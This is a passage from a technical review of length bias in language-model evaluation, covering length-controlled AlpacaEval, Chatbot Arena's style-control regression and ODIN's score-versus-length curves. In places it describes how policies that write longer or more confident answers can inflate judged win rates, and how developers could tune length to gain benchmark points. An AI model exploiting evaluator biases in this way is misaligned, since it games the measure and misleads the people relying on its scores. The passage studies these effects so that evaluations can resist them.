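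*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a possible case, a Llama 3 model whose responses became 1,883 characters longer on average after fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. The paper points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap in response length, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter responses to create that overlap.

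This is a reason for caution when developers use length control to defend a verbose model. In *GIFT* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the paper's method writes 4,291 tokens per response, compared with 2,203 with GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate is 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for GRPO, and the paper takes this as confirmation of better quality. That may be right, but GPT-4 Turbo's baseline responses on AlpacaEval average only 324 words. If the policy's responses to those instructions are near 4,000 tokens, the comparison at equal length is almost entirely extrapolation.

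Response length can also change a single model's length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied the limit without retraining the model. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at its best length the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger model. A developer could therefore gain several points by finding the length that scores best on the benchmark.

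The paper attributes the problem to the prompts, many of which have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. The paper therefore puts a word limit in every prompt and counts any response over the limit as a loss. This tests which model gives the better answer within a stated limit, which is a more practical question, but it mixes quality with compliance. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit about half the time and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B won 39%. On ordinary AlpacaEval, with length control, GPT-4 Turbo led 55% to 34%.

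### Style control on public leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes use a similar correction. Chatbot Arena introduced one in August 2024 with *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), which reported that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.

Style control adds the differences in style between two answers to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes:

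P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ_f × difference in feature f)

The features are the length in tokens and the amounts of headers, bold text and lists. The ranking uses only the models' strengths, which estimate how voters would choose if every model wrote in the same style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same method to Arena-Hard-Auto and found that length mattered more than any formatting feature.

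Arena's published coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249. Between two equally strong models with the same formatting, a lead of one standard deviation in relative length would therefore raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. *RSI Arena* estimated the coefficient from its own votes in two stages and got 0.169 and 0.394. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from −0.036 to 0.370, so it is compatible with both no effect and Arena's figure.

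The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It controlled for length, formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure together. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52%.

Small effects like this one can still change a ranking when many models are close together. With controls for all thirteen features, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell by 48. Those shifts can't be attributed to length alone. Longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the effects of features that usually occur together can't be cleanly separated in this data.

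They then checked whether the adjusted ranking agreed better with outside benchmarks of capability, and found no evidence that it did. A longer answer may be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes quality along with bias. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so readers can see which models' positions depend on style.

Style control also can't adjust for anything left out of the regression. If a developer trains a model to sound more confident instead of writing more, its adjusted rating could rise along with its raw rating. Lamparth and colleagues add that a feature's estimated weight depends on which responses are used to estimate it. A coefficient estimated from last year's models may not suit a policy whose style has since changed in training.

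### Score against length

Regression estimates how a model would do at a length it may never write. The alternative is to train policies that do write at different lengths, and compare them directly. *ODIN* (2024), which also proposes a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, trains many policies with each method, varying settings such as the KL coefficient, and plots each policy's judged score against its mean response length. The score is

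win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

A policy that wins on 60 of 100 prompts, loses on 30 and ties on 10 has a win score of 80, and one that does as well as the SFT model scores 50. The comparison uses only the policies on each method's Pareto front, meaning those that no other policy beats on score without writing longer responses.

Suppose the best policy from method A scores 70 with 300 tokens and the best from method B scores 66 with 200. Suppose also that A's best policy at 200 tokens scores 58, and that B's policies never score above 66 at any length. Then B is the better choice for anyone who wants 200-token answers, but A may be better for those who want 300. Comparing only the two top scores would favour A, and a single length-controlled number would not show that the choice depends on the length wanted.

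The curves can also be used to check whether a setting improves training or just shortens the responses. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a larger KL coefficient prevented large increases in length, but the win score fell as the policy stayed closer to the SFT model. Stricter limits on the size of PPO's updates raised the whole front by about 2.5 points, so they improved the win score at a given length.

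At equal average length, a judge's preference for long answers should help both methods about equally. The effect may not cancel completely, because two policies with the same average can distribute their tokens differently. One could write 300 tokens for every question, while the other writes 100 for simple questions and 500 for complex ones. Splitting the curves by prompt type would help account for this difference.

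The main drawback is the compute required, since each point on a curve takes a complete training run. The number of runs also affects the result, because a front made of the best of fifty runs tends to be higher than one made of the best of ten, even if the methods are equally good. *ODIN* gave some of the standard methods a larger search than its own, which makes its comparison with those methods more convincing. A developer who can run each method only once can still report its mean response length beside its win rate.
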